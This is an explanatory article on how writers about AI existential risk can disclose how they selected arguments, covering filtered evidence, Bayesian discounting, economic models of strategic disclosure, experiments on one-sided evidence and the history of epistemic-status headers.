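# Presentation norms that disclose selection in AI risk writing

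## What does it mean to disclose selection?

Disclosing selection means telling readers, through a statement or a format, how the writer chose which considerations to show or what the writer left out. Even honest writing involves selection, since no text has room for everything. Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control over the future. No experiment can settle in advance how large that possibility is, so most people encounter it through arguments in essays, books and reports, whose writers have already reached a view and present some considerations but not others.

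A persuasive essay on AI catastrophe might make three alarming points, all true as far as a reader new to the subject can check. The reader cannot see how the writer chose them. They may be the first three that came to mind, and the next seven would have pointed the same way. Or the writer may have gone through a long list and kept the frightening ones. Someone reading a reassuring essay likewise cannot tell whether the writer kept only the reassuring points. *AI Risks* (2023), an essay on the website of the security technologist Bruce Schneier, describes a debate among factions that sometimes attack one another's positions in public but more often "tout their viewpoints without acknowledging alternatives".

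Writers can use several conventions to disclose selection. An epistemic-status header, which began on blogs, is a note at the top of a text on how confident the author is, how much work the author did or what kind of claim the text makes. A section of considerations against gives reasons to doubt the text's own conclusion. Steelmanning means stating the strongest version of an opposing view that the writer can construct. A statement passes the stricter ideological Turing test if people who hold the view would think one of them had written it. A statement of what would change the author's mind names the author's cruxes, the claims on which the conclusion depends. A companion critique is a critical review by someone else, published with the case it criticises.

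All of these may make a reader think better of the author. How much they should change the reader's views about AI is a separate question, which takes a little probability theory to answer.

### Filtered evidence

A reader's prior is the probability they give a claim before seeing some evidence, and the posterior is the probability they should give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio connects the two: it is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. In odds form the rule is a single multiplication:

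$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

If the starting odds are even, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises them to 4:1, a probability of 80 per cent. Evidence that would turn up equally often whether the claim is true or false has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's belief, however vivid it is.

The hard part is deciding what the evidence is. *Filtered evidence*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the AI risk debate, defines the term as evidence that somebody selected because it supports (or opposes) a hypothesis. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) uses a coin to show how much the selection matters. The coin is biased to land heads either two thirds or one third of the time, and both are equally likely at the outset. Someone flips it ten times and announces that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up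 heads. If the speaker had decided beforehand to report those three flips whatever they showed, each head doubles the odds, and the listener should end at 8:1 in favour of a heads bias. If the speaker reports every head and nothing else, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the odds are 1:16. If the speaker had resolved to make the announcement only when the probability of a heads bias exceeded 98 per cent, the announcement alone should make the listener more than 98 per cent confident of that bias. The announcement is true and identical in all three cases, so the listener has to take into account the rule the speaker followed in making it.

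Grünwald and Halpern (2014) give the general form of the problem in *Updating Probabilities*. In one of their examples, two of three prisoners, a, b and c, will die. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer names b. If a considers only the fact that b will die, a's own chance of dying drops from 2/3 to 1/2. But it would have dropped just as far if the jailer had named c, and a already knew that at least one of the others would die. This reasoning must be wrong, because it would let a lower the chance to 1/2 without asking the jailer anything.

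Prisoner a went wrong by reasoning only about who might die and leaving out what the jailer would have said in each case. Taking a report at face value gives the right answer only if the informant was equally likely to make that report in every situation where it is true. Statisticians call this condition "coarsening at random", and Grünwald and Halpern show that it holds rather rarely. The alternative is to reason about the informant's whole policy, but the listener may not know how the informant chooses what to say. The listener may also be unable to list what the informant could have said, and may notice the need for such a list only after hearing the message.

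The reader of the AI essay has all of these difficulties at once. Disclosing selection gives the reader part of the missing selection policy. This can matter even when nobody lies. In the economic model of *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026), senders hold evidence that the receiver could verify, and they strategically choose which of it to suppress.

### Three points out of ten

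Suppose exactly ten considerations bear on whether AI risk is high or low. Each one independently favours "high risk" with probability 0.6 if the risk is high, and with probability 0.4 if it is low. A consideration that favours high risk has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and one that favours low risk cancels it. A reader starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that the risk is high, reads an essay with three points favouring high risk, and then learns one of the following.

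| What the reader learns | Likelihood ratio | Belief in high risk |
|---|---|---|
| The three points are a random sample of the ten | 1.5³ = 3.375 | 77% |
| The author would have shown three favourable points whenever at least three existed | 0.988 / 0.833 = 1.19 | 54% |
| The full count is seven for and three against | 1.5⁴ = 5.06 | 84% |
| The full count is three for and seven against | 1 / 5.06 = 0.20 | 16% |

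A reader who multiplies as if the considerations had not been selected gets 77 per cent. The full counts are also easy to work with, because three considerations on one side cancel three on the other, leaving four.

The 54 per cent needs more explanation. An author who goes looking for three favourable points will find them unless the ten contain two or fewer. That failure has a probability of about 1.2 per cent if the risk is high and 16.7 per cent if it is low, which leaves success rates of 0.988 and 0.833. So the essay was very likely to exist in either case, and nearly all the reader learns from it is that the author did not come up short. (Had the author come up short, the reader should have dropped to about 7 per cent. An author in that position will probably not publish an essay to announce it.)

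Grünwald and Halpern's condition explains why taking the essay at face value fails here. If only three of the ten considerations favour high risk, the one-sided author has to show exactly those three. If seven do, there are thirty-five possible trios, and an author who picks one at random has a one in thirty-five chance of showing any particular trio. The essay's three points are therefore most likely to appear together when no other considerations favour high risk. An author who samples at random from all ten is equally likely to show those three points in either case, so a random sample can be taken at face value.

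The correct discount is the change of belief that the considerations warrant, given how the author selected them. For the one-sided essay, the reader should move from 50 to 54 per cent, rather than to 77 as they first did. Discounting often lowers the reader's first estimate, but despite its name it can also raise it. A reader who went to 77 per cent and then learns that the full count was seven considerations for and three against should go up to 84. Adding three considerations against therefore strengthens the case if it shows the reader that there were only three, and seven on the other side, though the author may expect it to weaken the case.

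The table also shows that a bare admission of one-sidedness tells the reader little. A reader told "This essay presents one side" moves from 77 to 54 per cent, whether the truth about the ten considerations would have moved them to 84 or to 16. Disclosures in writing about AI are often of this kind. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace 2022) announces at the start "a list of holes" in the argument for existential risk. It outlines the argument first, and a footnote attributes the outline to countless conversations in the AI risk community and various reading. In a note to readers in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly and stay under human control, explain that they are stating a worldview and have not answered counterarguments point by point because the paper would have become several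 times longer. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, promises "some key arguments on both sides", acknowledging that there are others.

These statements are honest and helpful. Nobody who has read Grace's opening should conclude that arguments for risk are scarce because the list that follows has few of them. But none of the statements gives a count or a rule for working one out, so readers know they should correct for selection but have to guess by how much.

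### Why a selected case still counts

A one-sided case still deserves some weight. In the example it should move the reader by four percentage points, and it can justify a much larger shift. Suppose the same author has a harder task, which is to show seven favourable points whenever at least seven exist. The chance of succeeding is 0.382 if the risk is high and 0.055 if it is low, so an essay with seven points should raise the reader's probability that the risk is high to 87 per cent, even though the author is as one-sided as before.

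Yudkowsky made a related observation in a comment under the 2007 essay, about a "clever arguer" hired to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The listener should become more confident that there is a diamond with each point the arguer makes, because each one shows that the arguer had at least that many. The listener's confidence should then fall sharply at the word "therefore", which shows that the arguer has no more. The same thing happens with the ten considerations if an author lists every favourable one in turn. After the third, when there may be more to come, the reader should be at 54 per cent. If the author stops there, the reader knows that the other seven point the other way and should be at 16 per cent. Another commenter added, and Yudkowsky agreed, that a weak opening suggests the remaining arguments are weak too, since people usually lead with their best.

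*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* also warns against using "that argument was filtered" as an excuse to dismiss whatever one dislikes. A reader who is annoyed by a contrary argument has probably followed the dispute already and knows the best arguments on their own side. Such a reader has no reason to imagine that the opponent is hiding more evidence for that side, and is left with the facts. A newcomer who has heard only one side, however, should be wary. Yudkowsky's earlier essay *The Bottom Line* makes the same point more briefly, saying that if the cleverest arguer in the world points out that the Sun is shining, it does not follow that it is night.

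A selected case is stronger evidence the harder it would have been to make if the claim were false. According to *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, there are many false claims for which an arguer with ordinary resources cannot make a convincing case, so a convincing case is correlated with the truth. That is correct, but it depends heavily on the reader's standards. Someone whom any fluent essay can convince learns nothing from being convinced. So much has been written about AI risk that a capable writer on either side can surely find three decent points, so a short one-sided essay should have a likelihood ratio close to 1. A long, detailed one that survives checking is stronger evidence.

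### What the example leaves out

Real considerations about AI are not independent or equally weighty, and nobody knows how many there are. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, illustrates this. It lists ten short arguments, each with "selected counterarguments" beneath it.

According to a footnote to the list, the arguments often do not describe independent scenarios or use independent evidence, and some describe the same path to catastrophe using different concepts. Three of the ten, for instance, start from AI systems that are more capable than people. One treats these systems as agents with the wrong goals, one as a second species, and one as better decision-makers to whom people gradually hand over decisions. If three favourable points are three versions of the same point, the ratio for a random sample is 1.5, not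 3.375, and belief should rise to 60 per cent instead of 77. In the discussion below the list, one of its creators explained that they had not asked readers for a likelihood ratio for each argument because the ratios are not conditionally independent.

A complete list of considerations can mislead just as badly if the author doesn't say how much weight each one carries. If the tally stays at seven for and three against, but one of the three is an objection strong enough to multiply the odds by one tenth, the reader should end at 43 per cent, not 84.

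The size of the pool is the worst of these problems. One reader of the AI Impacts list, who was worried about AI, thought that none of the ten arguments explained why very well and voted for "you're not done finding arguments". Another thought the counterarguments so consistently bad that the compilers could not have been talking to good critics, and supplied better ones. From the other side of the dispute, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument to respond to and no single text that unifies it. Selection also happens before any one author sits down to write. If people who find a danger plausible spend years developing the case for it, while people who find it silly go and do something else, then an author who faithfully reports every argument in circulation still passes on a lopsided collection.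 (How lopsided is open to dispute. AI risk has had determined critics for years, and a reader who is willing to search can find them.)

So an author usually has no denominator to report. An honest author can still describe where they searched, roughly how long they spent, what they were looking for, and why they dropped things. The table's ordering carries over to actual essays, although its percentages do not. A reader who knows how the search went can correct for the selection better than one who knows only that the author favored one side.

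### Belief, trust and accuracy

Disclosing selection can change a reader's belief in the claim, their trust in the author, and the accuracy of their update. Belief here is the probability the reader gives to high risk. Trust is how honest and competent the reader thinks the author is. Accuracy is how close the reader's change of belief comes to the correct discount.

A disclosure can affect readers' trust, their belief and the accuracy of that belief in different ways. For example, a one-sided essay might raise its readers' belief to 77 per cent before the author admits to having shown only favourable points. One reader admires the frankness and stays at 77, trusting the author more but remaining just as wrong. Another drops to 54, which is correct. A third feels cheated and drops to 30, which is the largest fall in belief but is also inaccurate. A fall in belief doesn't prove that a disclosure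 worked, either. If the author disclosed that the full count was seven favourable points to three unfavourable, a reader who dropped to 54 would have moved away from the correct answer. A feature that raises trust signals good faith whether or not it carries any information about AI, so a one-sided writer might want to imitate it.

Experiments outside the AI debate show that readers can know they are seeing selected evidence and still fail to allow for it properly. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) gave students short summaries of six legal disputes and asked them to predict how many of twenty jurors had sided with the plaintiff. Some students saw only one side's arguments, with a reminder in every case that the jurors had seen more. Students who read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted 12.3 votes on average, those who read only the defendant's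 predicted 9.5, and those who read both predicted 11.3. One-sided readers also gave slightly narrower ranges of uncertainty (10.4 votes wide, against 11.1), although their predictions were no more accurate, and were less accurate among those who read only the plaintiff's side. The lean toward the side they had read was largest when both sides had strong and evenly matched arguments. If that carries over to AI risk, people who read a single essay may lean too far toward its side and be too sure of their conclusions, even when they know its arguments were selected.

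In a later experiment, Brenner and colleagues asked half the participants, before they made a prediction, whether they expected the missing side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. This question reduced the gap between plaintiff-only and defendant-only predictions from 7.1 votes to 2.7. Participants rated the missing side as only slightly weaker, so they had not been dismissing it and apparently just hadn't thought about it.

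In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) found much the same using numbers instead of arguments, with a selection rule that every participant knew. A computer drew six numbers between 50 and 150, and participants had to estimate their average. Each saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers that agreed with the guess, adding numbers that disagreed only if needed to reach a minimum of three. Suppose a participant guesses "above" and has seen 130, 110, 150 and 130, which average 130. The two missing numbers must be below 100 and are 70 on average, so the best estimate is 110. Participants had to answer questions showing that they understood the rule before they could begin, but a large share still averaged only the numbers they saw.

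Of the participants whose answers followed a stable pattern, 87 per cent either corrected exactly or did not correct at all. An average that looks like partial correction can therefore hide one group that understood the problem and another that ignored it. An on-screen reminder to think about the unseen numbers cut the neglect by about half. More laborious arithmetic increased it, even where the correction itself was no harder. A reader working through a long technical essay may be similarly occupied. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, report strong evidence of the same neglect in an investment game where people learn from others' outcomes.

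In the legal disputes, Brenner and colleagues told participants that chance had decided which side they would read, and in the number task, Enke's source was a computer program. Neither study therefore had an author whose candour might earn participants' trust. When a named writer admits to leaving things out, readers can also judge the writer, so tests of such admissions have to measure trust, belief and accuracy separately.

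## Can a one-sided writer imitate a candid one?

A one-sided writer can largely imitate a candid one without lying. Economists have studied this problem since about 1980 using the examples of salesmen, financial advisers and litigants, who have true evidence and choose how much of it to show to someone who knows they have an interest in the outcome. The early results were encouraging, because under the right conditions the interested party ends up showing everything.

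### Why silence should count against a writer

Suppose an AI company has a score from 0 to 10 on a safety test, every score is equally likely, and everyone knows that the company has one. It may publish the true score or keep quiet. If readers assumed that a quiet company had the average score of 5, companies with 6 or more would publish. The quiet ones would then have scores from 0 to 5, averaging 2.5, so those with 3, 4 or 5 would gain by publishing too. That leaves 0, 1 and 2, with an average of 1, so a company with 2 would publish, and then a company with 1 would too. Only a company with 0 has no reason to publish, so readers can infer that a quiet company scored 0.

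Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) proves a version of it for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may withhold them or describe them vaguely, but may not misreport them. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. (Milgrom acknowledges that Sanford Grossman had essentially the same argument, which Grossman published in 1981 in an article on warranties.) This works without an honest salesman, but only if the buyer knows what the salesman could have disclosed.

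Milgrom points out that the buyer in this model can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggests that one could instead make the number of pieces of data random and impossible to verify, but he doesn't explore that case.

Readers of essays on AI risk are nearly always in the unexplored case. Suppose that half of all companies never ran the safety test and cannot prove it, and that their models would have scored 5 on average. Readers should now estimate a quiet company's score at about 4.1, so the unravelling stops there, and any company that scored 4 or less can hide among those with nothing to publish. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) finds the same pattern in a series of models going back to Dye's in 1985, where unravelling fails when readers are unsure how much evidence the sender has and the sender cannot prove a lack of it.

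An author who leaves an objection out of an essay may have hidden it, never heard of it or thought it too weak to mention. Readers cannot tell which, so the omission does little harm to the author's credibility. Famous objections are an exception. A reader who knows the debate expects an essay on human extinction to discuss why people could not switch a dangerous system off, and will hold it against the author if it doesn't. Unravelling, in which readers' suspicion of omissions pushes authors to disclose, therefore most helps readers who already know the arguments and least helps newcomers.

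Even where the theory should work, people are less suspicious than it requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) found that senders in a laboratory game disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and that many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of AI risk essays get hardly any feedback on how large the risk really was. In another experiment, *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders who could disclose two attributes instead of one disclosed more unfavourable information because they expected receivers to be suspicious of a gap, but receivers did not become more suspicious.

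### The persuader who includes objections

*Strategic Argumentation* (Dziuda, 2006) models an expert advising a decision maker who must choose between two alternatives and does not know how many arguments exist. Applied to AI risk writing, the expert is the writer, the decision maker is the reader, and the alternatives are to conclude that AI risk is high or that it is low.

Each argument favours one side, and all arguments are equally important. The writer knows them all and can show any subset. The writer cannot invent an argument or misstate which side it favours, but also cannot prove that nothing is missing. An honest writer shows every argument, while a persuader wants the reader to conclude that the risk is high, whatever the arguments are. The reader doesn't know which of the two wrote the essay, and wants to estimate what share of all the arguments favours high risk.

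The persuader shows every favourable argument. If every persuader also hid all the contrary ones, readers would distrust essays with no contrary arguments, because honest writers rarely find that every argument supports the same side. Readers would trust an essay with just one contrary argument, because only honest writers would include one. Persuaders would then start including one too, and readers would come to distrust those essays as well. This adjustment stops only when every mixture of arguments that persuaders use leaves readers with the same belief.

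Suppose that there can be at most eighteen arguments, that six favour high risk, that the number against is equally likely to be anything from zero to twelve, and that half of all writers are persuaders. If we treat the numbers as continuous, as Dziuda does, her equation gives a cut-off of about four contrary arguments. A reader should then estimate that 60 per cent of all the arguments favour high risk, whether an essay presents six for and none against or six for and four against.

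A persuader who knows of six arguments for and twelve against can therefore hide eight or more of the contrary ones, and the reader will still estimate that 60 per cent of the arguments are in favour, when the true share is 33 per cent. An honest writer who found six arguments for and none against gets the same estimate, when the true share is 100 per cent, and can do nothing to correct it. If the essay gives six arguments for and five or more against, the reader can take it at face value, because a persuader would have cut some of the contrary arguments.

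A persuader includes objections to look honest, and the reader rationally gives them no weight. Fewer objections would mean a stronger case if the writer is honest but more missing objections if the writer is a persuader, and in equilibrium the two effects cancel exactly. The reader can instead use the number of favourable arguments, because both kinds of writer show all of them and neither can make one up. Dziuda shows that this number remains informative even when hardly any writers are honest.

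Persuaders succeed more easily where readers expect honesty, as they would in a forum whose members pride themselves on their candour. If nine writers in ten are honest in the example above, the cut-off falls from about four contrary arguments to about two, and the reader's estimate rises from 60 to 74 per cent. Dziuda proves more generally that as persuaders become rarer, their reports become more extreme and they succeed more often. Readers as a whole are still better off, because they meet honest writers more often.

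The reader may also not know which way the writer leans. Dziuda finds that in this case the reader should completely ignore a report with few arguments. An essay with many arguments for high risk can only come from an honest writer or from someone pushing that conclusion, so the reader knows which side might be incomplete. The reader can't tell this from a short, neutral-looking primer.

Knowing roughly how many arguments exist helps the reader in this model, and as the uncertainty about that number disappears, the reader learns everything. So if the writer is likely to be a persuader, the reader may do better with one who has done less research, because it is easier to guess how much that writer has left out. Dziuda's example is a newspaper with few reporters, which has less material to choose from.

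A persuader can also imitate the proportion of objections that a candid writer would include, not just their presence. In *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022), the sender's best strategy is roughly to claim that things are better than they are and then show a large body of evidence in the proportions expected if the claim were true. A writer who wants readers to think the case for catastrophe is strong but not overwhelming could include about as many objections as such a case would have.

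### How well the model fits essays

Some arguments in an essay matter more than others, whereas in Dziuda's model all contrary arguments are equally damaging. An essayist who needs four objections to seem candid can choose the four weakest, state them flatly and answer each one in the next sentence. This makes candour easier to fake than the model implies.

The same freedom can also help the reader. A persuader would rather leave out a strong objection in its most convincing wording, so finding one in an essay is some evidence that the writer is candid. The objection may also be new to the reader, in which case it bears on AI risk whatever the writer's reasons for including it. The advice to give contrary arguments no weight applies best to those a persuader would happily include.

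The model also assumes that the reader can rely on the number of favourable arguments. That number is much less reliable in an essay, which helps the persuader. An investor can check whether a fund charges a fee, but nobody can check in the same way whether advanced AI systems would tend to seek power, and people disagree about how much such a claim would show. A writer can also split one argument into three, and the overlapping items in AI Impacts' list show that this is easy to do even by accident.

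The honest type shows everything, but even candid essayists have to leave things out for lack of space. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 414 students that included such a limit. A sender saw whether an urn was red or yellow and drew balls from it labelled A, B, C or D. An A was most likely to come from a red urn and a D from a yellow one. The sender could show only one ball in some sessions and up to three in others, and earned more the more confident the receiver became that the urn was red. The receiver earned more for an accurate guess.

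When senders could show every ball they had drawn, they often held some back, showing only about two thirds overall. When they had ten or fifty balls to choose from, they showed nearly as many as the limit allowed, but picked the best ones. Readers who look for gaps in an essay would miss this kind of selection, because a writer with plenty of material doesn't need to leave any.

Receivers became more sceptical when the sender had more balls to choose from, but not sceptical enough. When the sender could select which balls to show, their guesses were too favourable by 5 to 12 points out of 100. Where senders could show three balls, the correlation between the urn's true colour and the receiver's guess was 0.59 if the sender had drawn three balls, 0.62 if ten, and 0.15 if fifty. The literature on AI risk looks much more like the fifty-ball case, and its readers are worse off than these students,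 who knew exactly how many balls the sender had drawn.

Farina and colleagues also found that some people behaved better than the theory predicts. A minority of senders showed their best balls when the urn was red but held them back when it was yellow, apparently because they did not want to mislead anyone. In the sessions with a single ball, 18 per cent of senders did this. Real candid writers may be more like these senders than like the type who shows everything, but a reader can't see the misleading arguments such a writer leaves out.

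Not all readers reason strategically, and Dziuda considers what would happen if a few took every report at face value. Essays with arguments on both sides would then persuade the rational readers more often than one-sided essays. Presumably some persuaders would write one-sided essays for the naive readers, which would make the rational readers more suspicious of such essays. So caveats might carry some information, as long as some persuaders benefit from leaving them out.

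### Two writers with opposite interests

If a reader cannot tell what a writer left out, an opponent may be willing to supply it. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that a sophisticated and well-informed reader may not need competition, and that competition is not generally enough for a reader who is neither. When the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, however, the reader needs less knowledge and sophistication.

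Any argument that damages one party helps the other, so somebody always wants to publish it. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, state that full revelation is the only equilibrium if, whatever the truth is, some sender wants it known. The reader doesn't have to know how many arguments there are, as long as the opponents do.

The AI debate meets this condition only in part. Someone who thinks catastrophe is likely and someone who thinks it nearly impossible will each point out what the other omitted. But neither has much reason to volunteer an argument that weakens both positions, such as that nobody has good enough evidence for a confident estimate, so a third participant has to make it.

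Gentzkow and Kamenica also give an example in which competition reduces disclosure. Two companies each sell a drug and can either reveal how well their own drug works for each patient or reveal nothing. If both reveal, each sells to 34 per cent of patients, and if neither does, each sells to 25 per cent. But a company that reveals alone gets 20 per cent while its rival gets 40, so neither reveals anything. If each could also reveal how well the other's drug works, full revelation would be an equilibrium. Similarly, a critic of an essay on AI risk adds more by examining the author's evidence than by only putting forward a rival view, but a critic outside an AI company may be unable to examine evidence that the company keeps private.

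Opponents can mislead readers too. According to Vaccari (2023), a reader who relies on well-informed opponents can make the right choice when the consequences of misreporting are severe enough to deter it. They rarely are in arguments about the future. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi find that letting each side in court try to show that the other withheld something relevant makes judgments worse unless there are appropriate safeguards. A critic can be as selective in accusing an author of hiding things as the author was in choosing what to show.

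### What a signal is worth once everyone sends it

Readers who cannot see how a writer chose the arguments can still ask how often candid writers and persuaders use a given convention. The figures in the table are invented for illustration. The reader starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that the writer is candid.

| Convention | Candid writers who use it | Persuaders who use it | Chance the writer is candid if it is present | Chance if it is absent |
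|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caveats, while many persuaders still omit them | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Caveats, once readers expect them | 95% | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| Letting outsiders pick the critics | 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |

At first, caveats are modestly informative. Candid writers are one and a half times as likely as persuaders to include them, so seeing caveats raises a reader's estimate that the writer is candid from 50 to 60 per cent. Readers begin to trust essays with caveats, and persuaders notice and start adding a paragraph of them, which takes ten minutes. Once 95 per cent of both groups include caveats, seeing them leaves the reader's estimate at 50 per cent, even though candid writers are as sincere as before.

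Far fewer candid writers let outsiders pick their critics, but a candid writer is six times as likely to do so as a persuader. A reader who starts at even odds should therefore be 86 per cent confident that a writer who does this is candid. A convention's value as evidence of candour depends on this ratio, which can be low even when most candid writers follow the convention.

All these percentages are about the writer and are not, on their own, evidence about AI. They help the reader decide how much weight to give the essay's arguments, such as whether three favourable points in the earlier ten-consideration example should mean 77 per cent or 54 per cent.

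### What makes a convention hard to fake

The ratio stays high only if persuaders have a reason not to copy the convention, so following it must disadvantage them more than it does candid writers. In Michael Spence's 1973 model, education signals talent to employers because talented workers find it easier to acquire. A convention that takes everyone the same effort, such as writing a long appendix, mostly screens out the lazy. Including a good objection disadvantages persuaders more, because if it makes readers less confident, it defeats the purpose of the essay. A candid writer loses nothing in that case, since they want readers to reach the right answer.

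Readers also have to be able to check that the writer did what the convention requires. Anyone can write "I looked hard for counterarguments", but if the writer lists the people they asked for objections, along with the replies, a doubtful reader can check the list. Most readers will never do so, but a persuader has to worry about the few who will.

A one-sided writer has more difficulty imitating a candid one when someone else controls part of what is published. A writer who chooses the critic can pick a gentle one, or a hostile one who argues badly, and then print only the convenient parts of the reply. In Milgrom and Roberts' analysis, competition between opponents works because the opponent decides what to reveal. Published critiques of AI risk reports differ a good deal in how much of this control the report's author gives up.

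Finally, the writer can commit to a selection rule before knowing what evidence it will select. In Yudkowsky's coin example, a listener could take the three heads at face value only if the speaker had chosen beforehand which flips to report. An essayist could publish a list of questions before starting the research, then answer every one. That would restore unravelling, since readers would see any unanswered question and could hold it against the author. Farina and colleagues discuss a similar remedy, in which a recruiter asks all candidates about the same parts of their work experience instead of letting them choose what to emphasise. They warn that it can backfire, because a sender who can choose from less evidence sometimes conveys less. A persuader who already knows the literature could also pick questions with convenient answers, so the commitment is most useful when it is made early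 or when somebody else sets the questions.

Conventions with these properties also burden candid writers. Finding outside critics takes time and contacts, which a person writing alone may not have. For this reason, 40 per cent of the candid writers in the table do without them. As a result, a reader who dismissed every essay without outside critics as one-sided would be wrong about the writer 31 per cent of the time.

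## What does an epistemic-status header tell the reader?

Most writers use an epistemic-status header to state their confidence in the conclusion, and very few use it to explain how they chose their arguments. The contents of a header can be useful, but its presence, like that of other caveats, is weak evidence of the writer's candour, because anyone can write one in a minute.

### From belief tags to a forum habit

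The convention began as a way to deal with old web pages. The pseudonymous blogger muflax, in *Epistemic State*, a page last modified in September 2011, describes not wanting to throw away old texts after a change of mind, but not wanting readers to mistake them for current views either. So muflax added markers to show whether the author still believed a text, believed part of it or never had. (The marker on the page that explains the markers is "believed".)

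The essayist Gwern, in *About This Website*, credits muflax with the idea of epistemic-status labels. Gwern kept muflax's labels for pages that make no ordinary claim, such as "log", "emotional" and "fiction", and replaced the rest with eight words for degrees of confidence: certain, highly likely, likely, possible, unlikely, highly unlikely, remote and impossible. The word shows how well supported Gwern thinks the essay is, or how likely its overall ideas are to be right. Separate tags cover how finished the page is and how important the topic is, so an essay can be marked as finished and important but unlikely to be right. Rice, in *Belief*, uses the same eight words on another personal site.

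The psychiatrist Scott Alexander worded each header to suit the post instead of choosing from a list. *Toward A Predictive Theory Of Depression* (2017), on his earlier blog Slate Star Codex, opens with "Total wild speculation". In *Why Are Transgender People Immune To Optical Illusions?* (2017), he tells readers not to take any of it seriously until other people have replicated and endorsed it. He kept the habit on his later blog, Astral Codex Ten, as in *Singing The Blues*. The evidence that he got the idea from Gwern is a comment by a user called quanticle under Raemon's *[Feature Idea] Epistemic Status* (2018), a LessWrong post. According to quanticle, Alexander uses headers only as disclaimers on wildly speculative posts. That is a little too strong, because Appleton's *epistemic disclosure* quotes one that reads "pretty good, but I make no claim this is original". If an author mostly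 labels the shaky posts, only readers who know this habit can suppose that the author is surer of the unlabelled ones.

The header was common on LessWrong by 2016, when Raemon wrote that it had reached a critical mass of adoption. In 2018, Raemon proposed adding a menu to the site that would let writers choose "Exploratory", "My Best Guess", "Authoritative" or no status. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, got an explainer for newcomers in 2022, *Epistemic status*, which suggests that writers link to it whenever they use the phrase. Posts that link to it include several from March 2025 about the risk of "lock-in", in which AI makes some bad state of the world very hard to reverse. The header has also spread to personal sites. Krycho's *Epistemic Status*, which is itself labeled "extremely confident", credits LessWrong and Slate Star Codex as the source of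 the practice.

Some better-known texts include an epistemic-status header without calling it one. Narayanan and Kapoor's note to readers is an example, and it discloses more about selection than most headers do.

### What authors put in headers

One commenter on Raemon's proposal counted six uses for the "epistemic status" header, including legal disclaimers and warnings about heavy mathematics. The table separates the uses that matter most here, with examples from the EA Forum explainer.

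| What the author reports | Example | What the reader still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | "Pretty confident. But also, enthusiasm on the verge of partisanship" | What the confidence rests on |
| Effort | About 40 hours of research and writing | Whether the author looked for opposing arguments |
| Type of source | One year in a junior consulting job, with five projects | Whether other projects are similar |
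| Purpose | A rambling and partly sentimental reflection on ten years of trying to do good | How much of it the author would defend |
| Selection | "I am engaging in highly motivated reasoning" | Which arguments the author left out |

Headers about selection are rare. Yudkowsky wrote a good one, quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality*, for an introduction to quantum mechanics. He warns readers that they are getting his view, that it is probably the majority view among theoretical physicists, and that he will not present other views in the early stages. Readers can then look for the opposing case elsewhere, whereas a header that read "80 per cent confident" would not have alerted them that it was missing.

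### What a reader can do with a confidence figure

In principle, a single number can make up for selection. In the earlier example of ten considerations, an author who starts at even odds and finds seven for high risk and three against ends at 84 per cent. Suppose this author publishes only three favourable points but writes "84 per cent" at the top. A reader who also started at even odds, and who trusts the figure, can go straight to 84 and ignore the question of how the author picked the points. (The reader shouldn't then update on the three points as well. The author has already counted them, and counting them twice would take the reader to 94.)

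Another author could reach the same number very differently. Someone who was 92 per cent confident of high risk before looking at the evidence, and who then found four considerations for high risk and six against, would also end at 84 per cent. But those ten considerations should move a reader from even odds down to 31 per cent. To tell the two authors apart, the reader has to know what each believed at the outset, and authors seldom put that in a header.

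Confidence is harder to express in words than in numbers. A commenter on Raemon's earlier post about headers recalled that intelligence agencies had worked hard to choose words such as "possibly" and "likely" for their reports, but that analysts gave very different answers when asked which probabilities they meant.

### Reporting effort instead

That earlier post, Raemon's *Epistemic Effort* (2016), proposes that authors report what they did to check an idea rather than how sure they feel. The suggested steps start with idle musing and go on to setting a five-minute timer to look for flaws, talking to people whose judgement the author respects, building a model that makes predictions, reviewing the literature and running a randomised controlled trial. In the post's own header, Raemon reports five minutes of serious thought, some thought about how to test the idea, 45 minutes of writing, and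 more than 80 per cent confidence that the proposal was worth trying.

Describing the research behind a piece has an advantage over stating confidence, because people are often sincerely overconfident but rarely mistaken about whether they reviewed the literature. A sceptical reader can also ask what they read.

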